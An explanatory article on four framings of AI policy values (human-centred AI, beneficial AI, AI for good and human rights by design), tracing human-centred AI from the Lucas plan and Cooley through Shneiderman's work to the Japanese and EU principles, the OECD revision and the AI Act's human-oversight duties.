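# Human-centred AI, beneficial AI, AI for good and human rights by design: four ways of stating the values of AI policy

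## What it means to frame the values of AI policy

Human-centred AI, beneficial AI, AI for good and human rights by design are phrases that governments, international bodies and companies use to state what artificial intelligence (AI) should be for. They appear in laws, national plans, summit declarations and company websites. The phrases came out of different communities, emphasise different values and can lead to different advice in hard cases, but they are often used interchangeably in the same document.

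Human-centred AI (usually "human-centric" in EU law) is AI designed or governed around human needs, abilities and control. Beneficial AI is AI whose overall effects are good for people or for humanity. AI for good, or AI for social good, is the use of AI to address recognised social problems such as disease, hunger or disasters. Human rights by design means building the requirements of human rights law into a system from the start and checking that the system meets them throughout its use.

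### Where the phrases appear

The consequences of ignoring a phrase depend on the kind of text it appears in. They are mildest for a principles document, in which a government, company or other body publishes the values its AI should follow, usually without legal force. A company that breaks its own principles may be criticised in the press, but as a rule nobody can take it to court for that alone.

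A national AI strategy is a government's plan for AI in its country. It typically covers research funding, training and the use of AI in public services, and includes a passage on values. Most observers regard Canada's strategy, published in 2017, as the first. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had one, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026).

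Governments negotiate international declarations at summits or in bodies such as the United Nations (UN). Signing one is a political commitment but seldom a legal one, and states with quite different aims must all accept the wording. Regulators and courts enforce binding law, which covers statutes, treaties and EU regulations such as the AI Act. The word "human-centric" expresses an aspiration in a strategy, but in a law's statement of purpose it can affect how a judge interprets the duties that follow.

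### What a framing is

Each of the four phrases expresses a framing, a way of describing an issue that selects what counts as the problem, which values matter and which remedies look sensible. The idea entered policy studies largely through Donald Schön and Martin Rein, whose book *Frame Reflection* (1994) dealt with disputes that persist despite more facts because the parties disagree about what the dispute is about. Braun quotes their description of frames as "underlying structures of belief, perception, and appreciation" in *Between representation and narration*, a survey of the field. A situation such as urban poverty or a new technology has far more features than anyone can attend to. People who share a frame attend to a few of them and arrange them into a story about what is wrong that also hints at what to do.

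In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that people who frame an issue may define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a given text may not do all four. His example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and pointed towards American support for the other side. Entman considered what a frame leaves out as important as what it includes, because readers who see only one account of a problem have little material for building another.

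Survey experiments show that the effect can be large. Entman recounts one in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of those told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die. On a real policy issue, Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock found that most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

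It is less clear how far this carries over to AI policy. Those respondents answered on the spot, whereas officials who draft an AI strategy may argue over it for months and have interests to defend. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. In *Approaches to policy framing*, Dodge and Metze (2024) review 68 articles from four policy journals and list among the field's main questions whether frames influence policies or policies are themselves manifestations of framing.

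Framing does not have to be deliberate, either. Entman allows that communicators often frame things without being aware of it, so Braun's reading of him as describing conscious manipulation seems too strong. A minister who speaks of "AI for good" may simply see AI that way, or may have picked the phrase to win over a sceptical public, and the wording would be the same in both cases. A successful phrase also becomes hard to reject. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once most people accept a term, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. A delegate who objects to "human-centred AI" at a summit, for example, first has to explain what else AI should be centred on.

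### Economic growth or social problems

Inga Ulnicane, who studies the politics of technology at De Montfort University in Britain, applied this way of thinking to AI policy by asking what purpose governments and others give for developing AI. Her 2022 study covered 49 documents published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks in the EU and the United States. She read them against two frames from older technology policy. In the economic frame, the problem is that a country may fall behind its rivals, and the remedy is investment, research and skilled workers. In the other, the problem is a "societal challenge" such as climate change or ill health, which AI should help to solve.

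Ulnicane set out to study a controversy between growth and social progress in AI policy, but found no open one. The documents usually presented the two side by side, and their writers assumed that they go together and hardly discussed what to do when they do not. In one document, the European Commission warned that "European industry cannot miss the train." Ulnicane replied that it could take another train, and asked where it actually wanted to go. She was equally critical of the social passages, which presented AI as a technical fix for problems that also need political and economic change.

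Ulnicane argues that putting growth first is also a choice of values, although some scholars describe the shift towards social goals as a "normative turn" in technology policy, as if values had been absent before. Economic competitiveness is therefore a rival to all four phrases, and later counts suggest that it is a strong one. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies published from 2017 to 2025. Of these, 59 contain the goal of becoming an AI leader and 68 the principle of ethical use, but only 23 include human rights among their goals, and fewer than 35 mention respect for human dignity. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports that economic competitiveness appears in 95 percent of the strategies in its sample.

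Faveri and Bhasin gave each theme a 1 or a 0, so a single sentence on ethics scores the same as a chapter, and they left out strategies they could not read in English. Despite these limits, the gap between 68 and 23 is wide. Nearly all the strategies support ethics in general terms, while fewer than a third make human rights a goal.

In the EU, the same plans pursue both purposes. AlgoSoc's *Bigger And Faster Or Better And Greener* (2025) cites the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, which calls for democratic safeguards but also for speed, for the sake of competitiveness. *What is the point of AI made in Europe* (2024), an essay on the London School of Economics (LSE) blog, distinguishes two kinds of European "AI sovereignty". In one, public authorities work with European technology companies to compete with the United States and China. The other would hold Europe to its promise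 of "human-centric AI" and put citizens' interests first, even where that means pushing back against companies. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) listed the idea of an AI "race" among the assumptions that policymakers repeat without examining. He argued that racing may get in the way of adopting AI for the common good, and recommended asking whose interests an assumption serves.

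Ulnicane's two frames classify policies by what AI is for. "AI for good" clearly fits the societal challenges frame, but the other three phrases fit less neatly. A company can build a hiring tool purely for profit and still ask whether the tool treats applicants equally, or whether a recruiter can overrule it. Telling the four framings apart therefore requires looking more closely at the values they draw on.

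### Welfare, rights and agency

Welfare is how well people's lives go, including their health, safety, income and happiness. It comes in amounts, so a planner can at least try to add it up and accept a small loss to some people for a larger gain to others. Rights limit what may be done to a person, even for a good cause. Agency is people's control over their own lives.

Suppose a care service wants to put an AI fall detector in the flat of an 80-year-old woman who lives alone. Cameras film the rooms, and the software calls an ambulance if she falls. Suppose too that people who have the detector live longer. On welfare grounds, the service should install it. But if the service hides the cameras without asking her, it violates her privacy, even if she never notices and nobody misuses the images.

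Suppose she agrees to the cameras, so this objection no longer applies. Over the next year, with her consent at each step, the software also starts to lock the cooker at night, plan her meals and tell her daughter when the pavements are too icy for a walk. Her health has never been better and nobody has wronged her, but she has less agency because she decides less and less of her own day. She can regain it by switching the system off, but then if she falls and breaks her hip, she may lie on the kitchen floor for hours.

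Philosophers disagree about how deep these divisions go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out the main positions. Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat ordinary social aims such as greater national wealth. Robert Nozick called them side constraints on the pursuit of good results. Warren Quinn argued that people should have the main say over their own bodies and minds because denying them that say is an indignity, whatever it does for overall welfare. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, argued that society should protect rights because doing so produces the most welfare in the end. A follower of Mill could also object to the hidden cameras, but on the ground that secret filming by care services will make society a worse place to live.

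Few philosophers treat rights as absolute, and many would allow even a very strong right to be overridden to prevent a great many deaths. Rights also overlap with the other two values. On one theory, their function is to give the holder control over what others must do, as when the woman waives her objection to the cameras, which brings them close to agency. On the rival theory, they protect the holder's interests, which brings them close to welfare. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, adds that rights cover opportunities as well as fair procedures. Sentencing someone without a proper trial can infringe human rights whatever a fair trial would have decided, and so can denying someone the opportunity of medical treatment. "What may not be done to a person" is therefore shorthand that must also cover some things others may not withhold. Sen drew a firmer line between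 welfare and agency. In his 1984 lectures, published as *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, he treated well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, "neither of which can subsume the other".

AI policy usually draws these values from two international reference points. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals on matters such as poverty, health and climate. According to UN's *Shared blueprint for peace* (2026), all 193 member states adopted them in 2015, with 2030 as the deadline. International human rights law is the body of treaties and other rules through which states take on legal duties towards people, and the UN reports that every member state has ratified at least one of the nine core treaties. A government that misses an SDG target falls short of an aim, whereas one that breaks a human rights treaty fails in a duty and often wrongs a particular person. Falling short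 of the SDGs is common. UN's *SDGs Report Key Messages 2026* (2026) puts only 36 percent of the 139 targets with trend data on track or making moderate progress.

### Five questions for comparing the framings

People who share all three values can still disagree about the fall detector over any of five questions.

1. Whose interests count? The woman's do, obviously. But the cameras also catch her visitors, her daughter sleeps better, and taxpayers save on hospital beds. Some framings reach much further, to humanity as a whole.
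2. Which value comes first when welfare, rights and agency pull apart?
3. What may not be traded away? This is separate from the ranking. Someone can put welfare first and still refuse, at any price, to film people in secret.
4. Who decides? It could be the engineers, the woman herself, the care service, a regulator or a court, and they will not all know or want the same things.
5. What would count as failure? The answer should be something an outsider could check, such as no drop in serious falls, a camera that nobody agreed to, or an off switch that the woman cannot reach.

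## Human-centred AI as a way of designing machines

Human-centred AI began in Britain in the 1970s as an approach to designing machines for work. The engineers and trade unionists who developed it wanted computers to leave skilled people in charge of their jobs. The word "human-centric" appeared in EU law decades later.

### The Lucas plan

Lucas Aerospace designed and made aircraft systems at thirteen sites across Britain, and about half of its output was military. Between 1970 and 1975 it laid off about 5,000 workers. By then, its shop stewards, who represent union members on the factory floor, had formed a committee covering all the sites. They concluded that ordinary union pressure would not save jobs, and began to work out what else the factories could make. McLoughlin (2017) recounts in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* that 33 of them met the industry minister, Tony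 Benn, in November 1974, and that Benn came away full of admiration.

The committee launched its plan in January 1976. It contained more than 150 product ideas, along with market analysis and details of the company's staff and equipment, according to MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan*, a page from a London archive of social movements. The ideas included wind turbines and hybrid power packs. The company never carried out the plan. MayDay Rooms attributes this to a Labour government and unions that could not press the management hard enough. McLoughlin, who read declassified government files, instead attributes it to ministers, who did not favour the plan because they thought the committee would upset a defence industry that provided jobs, export earnings and Britain's weapons.

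The stewards had claimed a say in what they made as well as how they made it. No later version of human-centred design described here goes as far on who decides.

### Cooley and Rosenbrock on deskilling

Mike Cooley, a shop steward at Lucas's Willesden site and one of the plan's leading figures, developed its ideas into an argument about design. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) criticised Taylorism, the "scientific management" of the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, under which managers do the thinking and tell each worker in detail what to do. Cooley believed that computers were now bringing Taylorism into the design office. Engineers consider a design good if it reduces uncertainty, and they see human judgement as a source of uncertainty, so they design it out. The jobs that remain take less skill, and workers lose the skills they no longer use. Cooley thought this was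 bad for workers and also bad engineering, because people's ability to cope with the unexpected makes a system more robust.

Cooley's main example was the lathe, on which a skilled turner shapes metal. A numerically controlled lathe follows a program, which somebody writes as commands about points, lines and surfaces. The turner's knowledge goes into the program, and the turner is left minding the machine. Cooley pointed to an alternative that the engineer David Gossard had worked on at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The turner produces the program by doing the job, moving a crank or joystick while watching the tool cut a simulated piece of metal on a screen. Large companies and funding bodies showed little interest, which Cooley considered a political judgement rather than a technical one.

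Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, made a similar case for office work. According to Cooley, Rosenbrock saw two ways to computerise design. A company could break designers' knowledge down into a sequence of simple choices, so that someone with less training could do the job, or it could give designers better instruments. Rosenbrock built such an instrument for engineers who design control systems. The computer did the calculations and displayed how stable a system was, how fast it responded and how sensitive it was to disturbances. The engineer used this information to decide what to change.

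Cooley had little evidence for his claim that software deskills architects. He relied on a report from a meeting where local authority architects said that colleagues who had spent two or three years assembling buildings from a program's stock parts struggled to find normal design work. Cooley himself called for research into whether the harm was inherent in computer-aided design or came from how employers used it.

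The European Economic Community put £3.8 million into an alternative, a three-year project in which nine partners from Denmark, Germany and Britain were to design a human-centred manufacturing system. Cooley's article appeared in the first volume of *AI & Society*, a journal he had helped to found. In *Architect or Bee?*, the journal's editor, Karamjit Gill (2016), links the Lucas plan with Scandinavian work on democratic participation and a German movement to humanise work, and presents these as the basis for a European programme around 1990 on "anthropocentric", or human-centred, systems. Gill was part of the movement and may overstate its influence, but the programme's name shows that the idea had reached European policymakers long before the current wave of AI policy.

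### The usability tradition

Another line of work uses almost the same words but is much less political. According to Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, operators before the Second World War had to adapt to machines through training. After the war, designers increasingly adapted machines to operators, and with the arrival of the personal computer this work grew into the study of how people interact with software.

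ISO 9241-210, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out the approach under the name "human-centred design". It aims to make interactive systems more usable, meaning that particular users can achieve particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. Designers find out who will use a product and in what setting, specify what those users need, produce a design and test it. They repeat these steps until the design meets the users' needs.

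A team that followed the standard at Lucas might have given the turners clearer screens and fewer chances to make mistakes. The standard would not have required the team to ask who should write the programs, who should own the lathes or whether the factory should make military parts. It uses the term "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" to include other people whom a system affects, but the organisation that commissions the product still decides what to build and who profits from it.

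### Shneiderman's two axes

The phrase "human-centred AI" became common in computer science from the late 2010s. Stanford University founded the first research institute under that name in 2018, according to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026). The best-known framework came in 2020 from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who had spent his career working on making software usable.

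Engineers had long worked with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argued that this trade-off is often unnecessary. He drew human control and automation as separate axes, so a device can be high on both.

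The table places four devices on his grid, along with four ways he describes of giving a patient pain relief.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. | Phone camera. The patient squeezes a trigger, and software works out a suitable dose. |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap. A drip delivers a fixed dose at regular intervals. | Airbag. Software chooses the doses from body sensors. |

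A phone camera automatically sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands. But the user sees the picture before taking it, and can tap the screen if the camera has focused on a bush instead of a friend. The pain pump in the same corner of the grid also divides control between the user and the software. Sensors cannot measure how much pain a patient feels, so the patient asks for relief, and the software prevents an overdose.

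Shneiderman does not think every system should combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano because they enjoy doing it themselves. He also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. Boeing's designers were so sure of an automatic flight-control system on the 737 MAX that they left it out of the pilots' manual, and two of the aircraft crashed. Too much human control can also be deadly, so a trigger-operated pain pump typically locks for six to ten minutes after a dose.

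The grid is useful mainly because it rules out the excuse that a highly automated product must leave its users with little control. It is less useful for settling disputes, because Shneiderman offers no way to measure control and leaves that to future research. For example, he counts lifts among the successes, although passengers choose little more than the floor.

Control is also different from skill. Someone who has only used a phone camera controls the picture but may never learn what an aperture is. Cooley would have objected to this, and Shneiderman lists deskilling among the difficult questions that remain. The grid also doesn't cover decisions made before anyone uses the device. If the woman with the fall detector can cancel a call to the ambulance, the detector scores well on both axes, whether or not she had any choice about the cameras.

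### Whether people and AI do better together

Human-centred designers generally favour augmentation, which means using AI to extend what people can do instead of replacing them. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) traces this hope to the American psychologist Joseph Licklider, who imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. Cooley distrusted even this idea. He argued that if symbiosis means giving the routine parts of a design to the computer and the creative parts to a person, it is a return to Taylorism, because nobody can predict at what point in the calculations the designer will have to step in.

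Augmentation is easiest to defend if a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* that statistically pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

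The unit was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI did better than people working alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

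Two experiments with the same set-up illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent, so people would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. Across all the experiments, combinations outperformed the better of the two by an effect size of 0.46 when people were stronger, and underperformed it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

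The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI reduced performance when the task was to choose between fixed options, but seemed to improve it when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image. The estimated gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and the pattern was much the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outliers removed.

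The shortfall rests on far less data than the gain, since only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and the authors checked only 30 at each stage. Peer-reviewed experiments also lag behind the technology, so current AI systems are probably stronger than most of those in the sample. If the 2024 pattern holds, stronger systems would widen the shortfall. The bird result also looks less typical in the new data, because adding AI no longer improved on people by a wide margin where they were stronger than the AI.

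Combinations of people and AI did better, on both comparisons, when the two handled separate parts of the task, which counts somewhat against Cooley. The authors treat this as a lead for future experiments, since studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. They also say their estimates do not establish what happens to learning or skills over time, which was Cooley's main concern.

Where the evidence shows that AI alone does a job better, giving a person the final say may reduce accuracy, which in medicine or aviation can lead to deaths. Defenders of human control can still appeal to agency, legal responsibility or the need for someone who can cope when the machine fails. But then they should admit that human control may reduce welfare, instead of promising that people and AI will always do better together.

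### Displacement, enhancement and replacement

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, thinks the usual discussion of human-centred AI has the wrong starting point. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) defines AI as any relationship in which a machine or algorithm appears to take over some human cognitive labour. By this definition, even an abacus can be AI. Guest then classifies these relationships by how they affect the cognitive labour of the people involved.

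- **Enhancement** is beneficial and builds skill. People who learn the abacus get better at mental arithmetic.
- **Replacement** is neutral and leaves skills more or less as they were. An adult who can already add loses little by using a calculator.
- **Displacement** is harmful, because it erodes skills or stops people acquiring them, and it often hides the labour of others. A child who relies on a calculator too early may not learn to add.

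The categories can overlap, and the same calculator falls under different ones depending on who uses it. This is an advantage over Shneiderman's grid, in which each device has a single place regardless of what its user already knows.

The labels are harder to apply when people lose their work. Mary Smith earned her living in 1930s London as a "knocker-upper", waking dockers with a peashooter. Guest classes the alarm clock as replacement, and therefore neutral, although it automated her whole trade. Yet Guest classes the electronic computer as displacement, partly because it pushed out the women who had done calculations by hand. A trade unionist such as Cooley would want to know why Guest counts the loss of these women's jobs but not of Smith's.

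Guest also classifies three uses of current AI as displacement without exception, namely language models for essays, image generators for art and chatbots for company. That seems too sweeping. Bastani and colleagues, whom Guest cites, found that generative AI can harm learning in high-school mathematics, but the title of their published paper limits the finding to AI "without guardrails". Guest's worry still holds despite the gains that Vaccaro and colleagues report, because a student can hand in a better essay with AI and be a worse writer at the end of the year.

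Guest argues more broadly that all AI already involves humans. Programmers write the software, other people produce the data, and low-paid workers label examples and correct outputs out of the user's sight. Guest compares this with the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. On this view, "human-centred" cannot distinguish good AI from bad, and companies that use the phrase should first acknowledge the people their products depend on.

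The point about hidden labour is a good one, but people can be involved in a system without having much control over it. People wrote the protocol for *AutoAnalysis* and ran the studies its agents read, but the agents judged more than 15,000 records and the authors checked a few dozen. A designer who cares about human control has to ask how much of the work anyone could still understand and correct.

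### Users and groups

Usability testing, Shneiderman's grid and most experiments on human-AI teams focus on one person and one machine. Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, argue that this focus misses effects on groups and institutions. Their example is ChatGPT. Before and after its release, OpenAI collected ratings from individual users and had experts try to provoke harmful answers. These methods can reveal false or offensive answers, but they are poorly suited to showing how a university changes once many of its students use the system, which students know how to use it well and which get caught.

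Wang and colleagues recommend observing workplaces and schools over long periods, involving the people affected, and tracking both direct and indirect effects. They do not want a single verdict on whether ChatGPT is good for society, because an average would hide who gains and who loses. Their cases, drawn from news coverage in the spring of 2023, illustrate the problem but cannot show how large it is. They accept that some definitions of human-centred AI already include communities and society, and mainly criticise how developers put the idea into practice.

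The fall detector shows how much a user-centred test can miss. Testers could sit with the woman in her flat and confirm that she understands the alarm, can cancel it and likes having it. But they would not learn that the care service has halved its home visits across the town because every client now has a detector.

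## Human-centred AI as a principle of law and policy

Governments took up the phrase "human-centred AI" in 2019. Between March and June, a Japanese government council, the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G20 group of large economies all issued texts that used "human-centric" or "human-centred". The phrase now also appears in the first article of the EU's AI Act. Designers had used it to mean a way of making products, but governments use it to mean a set of values that AI should respect.

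### Japan's social principles

In Japan, the term "human-centric AI" appeared in a brand name before it appeared in policy. Fujitsu announced a product called "Human Centric AI Zinrai" in 2015. In March 2019, the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI set out three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and seven principles, beginning with a "Human-Centric Principle".

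Under that principle, AI must not infringe the fundamental rights in Japan's constitution and in international standards. It should extend people's abilities and let them pursue their own well-being. People should not become too dependent on AI or use it to manipulate others, and they "must judge and decide for themselves how to use it". The principle covers welfare, rights and agency, but the council did not rank them.

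The council hoped that AI would ease the labour shortage in an ageing country. A fall detector that reduces home visits would help, but it would also make the care service and the woman it monitors more dependent on AI. A town official could not work out from the principle how much dependence is too much.

The council also partly reversed the older idea of human-centred design, in which designers adapt machines to people. Mike Cooley, for example, wanted the lathe to fit the turner. The council expected people to adapt to machines as well. It wanted Japan to become an "AI-Ready Society", which it explained as "a society adapted to the use of AI", with changes to schools, companies and public services. Some of this adaptation gives people more control, since someone who knows how data can be biased is harder to mislead.

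The Japanese government also counts the principles as human rights policy. Its action plan on business and human rights, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Japan*, lists them among the measures already in place.

### The EU guidelines

The European Commission said that its AI strategy of April 2018 put people at the centre of AI development. It then appointed a High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are not binding, and critics accused the group's industry members of softening them.

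*Human-centricity in AI governance* (Sigfrids and colleagues, 2023) quotes two descriptions of "human-centric" AI. One commits AI to "the service of humanity and the common good", with the aim of making people better off and freer. The other describes an approach that "strives to ensure that human values are central" to the way people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI, "by ensuring respect for fundamental rights". The first is mainly about results and comes close to beneficial AI, while the second is about rights. For example, hidden cameras that saved old people's lives might fit the first description but would not meet the second.

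The group turned these aims into seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) endorsed on the same day:

- human agency and oversight
- systems that are secure, reliable and safe
- privacy and careful management of data
- transparency
- fair treatment of a diverse public, without discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
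- accountability for what AI systems do

Oversight can take three forms. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, people help to design the system and monitor it while it runs. A human in command can look at the system's wider effects, including social and economic ones, and decide whether to use it. This last form is closest to what the Lucas shop stewards had demanded, although the guidelines do not specify who should be in command. The Commission added that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

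The Commission and the Japanese council differ slightly on automation. The Commission wanted AI applications to "enhance people's abilities, not replace them". The Japanese council saw replacing some human labour as one way AI can extend human abilities. Both positions are called human-centric, though a trade union could find support in the first and an employer in the second.

The Commission also had a commercial motive. It expected "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI" to give European companies a competitive advantage, and called ethical AI "a win-win proposition", though it also said that respect for rights is essential in itself. The win-win claim makes an assumption that Ulnicane found across AI policy, that growth and social aims go together. This assumption leaves officials without guidance when an ethical product is more expensive.

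### From a procedure to a list of values

The ISO standard on human-centred design gives a team steps to follow, from studying users to testing the product. The policy texts of 2019 contain no comparable procedure for deciding whether AI is human-centric, although the expert group's guidelines include a list of questions for companies to try out.

The meaning of "human" also broadened, because in design it was mostly the person using the product, while in the policy texts it can also be a worker, a citizen or humanity as a whole. The interests of these groups sometimes conflict. For example, a bank's customers may like an AI system that approves loans in seconds, while the bank's staff lose their jobs because of it.

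The older meaning did not disappear. *Comparison of AI guidelines*, a table from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, includes a passage from the EU guidelines on dividing work between people and AI. The passage calls for "human-centric design principles" and a "meaningful opportunity for human choice", which is close to what Cooley and Shneiderman had in mind.

### The OECD's change of wording

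The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May 2019. It contains five principles for everyone involved in AI and five recommendations to governments. In June the G20 (2019) supported the principles but only took note of the recommendations. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so governments with very different ideas about rights had accepted "human-centred values".

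The OECD headed its second principle "Human-centred values and fairness". Under it, the OECD called on those who build or run AI to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and gave examples such as dignity, privacy and labour rights. "Human-centred values" was in effect a name for all of these.

In May 2024 the OECD revised the text. *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* records that the heading became "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", with fairness and privacy added at the end. The OECD kept the idea of human-centred values but moved it from the heading to the paragraph below, which now covers "the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred values". The preamble still promotes a "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI", and the OECD introduces the principles on its website under the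 title *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*.

The OECD explained that it had expanded some headings for clarity. The new heading is clearer, but the paragraph is arguably less clear. "Human-centred values" used to be the name of the whole list and is now one item on it, next to human rights and democratic values. This suggests that human-centred values add something to the other two, but the OECD does not specify what. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such changes, still uses "human-centred values" for the whole list.

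A less conspicuous change is probably more useful. In 2019 the OECD's example of a safeguard was a "capacity for human determination", which is vague. In 2024 the OECD changed this to a capacity for "human agency and oversight", the same words as the first EU requirement, and extended it to deliberate misuse and to uses that the maker did not intend. Another principle now covers people's ability to override, repair or retire a system that behaves badly. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, have endorsed the principles.

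### What the phrase does in the AI Act

Article 1 of the AI Act states that the law's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Promoting uptake means that the EU wants people and companies to use more AI of this kind, and also wants to protect them from harmful AI.

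The phrase also appears in the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and explain the law's reasons. Recitals create no duties, but judges use them to interpret the articles. Recital 6 calls for AI to be a human-centric technology and a tool for people, with human well-being as the ultimate aim, which is almost exactly the wording the Commission used in 2019. Recital 27 lists the expert group's seven requirements. The Act's long article of definitions does not include "human-centric", and no authority can fine a company simply because its AI is not human-centric.

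Authorities can fine a company for neglecting human oversight, which is the subject of Article 14. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in areas such as education, policing, border control and employment. Take software that ranks job applicants. The company that makes it must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In practice, a recruiter must be able to do five things:

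1. understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
3. interpret the rankings correctly
4. ignore, override or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the software
5. stop the system safely.

The measures must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system works. Under Article 26, the employer must also assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules are stricter for AI that identifies people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a station to a watch list. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Breaking the oversight rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

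These duties are much more precise than anything in the 2019 texts. They also rest on the assumption that human involvement improves decisions, which Vaccaro and colleagues' results put in doubt where the AI outperforms the person. If that holds for hiring, a recruiter who overrides the rankings may make them worse, and may reintroduce a prejudice that the software lacked. Knowing about automation bias does not eliminate it. Article 14 ensures that the recruiter can intervene, but contains no test of whether intervening improves decisions. The case for Article 14 therefore rests partly on other grounds for human control, such as legal responsibility.

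### When the oversight duty starts

The duty does not apply yet. The Act came into force in August 2024, its bans on certain uses of AI began to apply in February 2025, and most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to reduce the burden of EU digital law. The European Parliament adopted the AI part in June 2026, as Raposo (2026) recounts in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

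Under the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring software start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives August 2028 as the start date for the remaining high-risk systems, those built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and started on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows the whole Act in effect in 2028.

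According to Mills, the amendments do not change the content of the oversight duties. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* page lists changes elsewhere, including simpler obligations for smaller organisations and new restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent. Raposo, a law scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and believes that Brussels has only gained time. Someone who wants stronger protection could agree, but regret the delay because it postpones that protection. By December 2027, more than eight years will have passed since the expert group listed human oversight first.

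### Objections to the policy version

Sigfrids and colleagues, researchers in Finland, want to keep human-centred AI as a principle and have governments use it to steer technology towards human flourishing and the common good. They think policy papers have made the principle too weak to do this.

Part of the problem, in their view, is that policymakers took a concept from product design without adapting it to government. Design methods deal with how people use a product, so officials who rely on them begin to see citizens as "user groups". The officials check whether people can find their way around a benefits website, but may never ask how much power the supplier has gained over the ministry or how making the hardware affected the environment.

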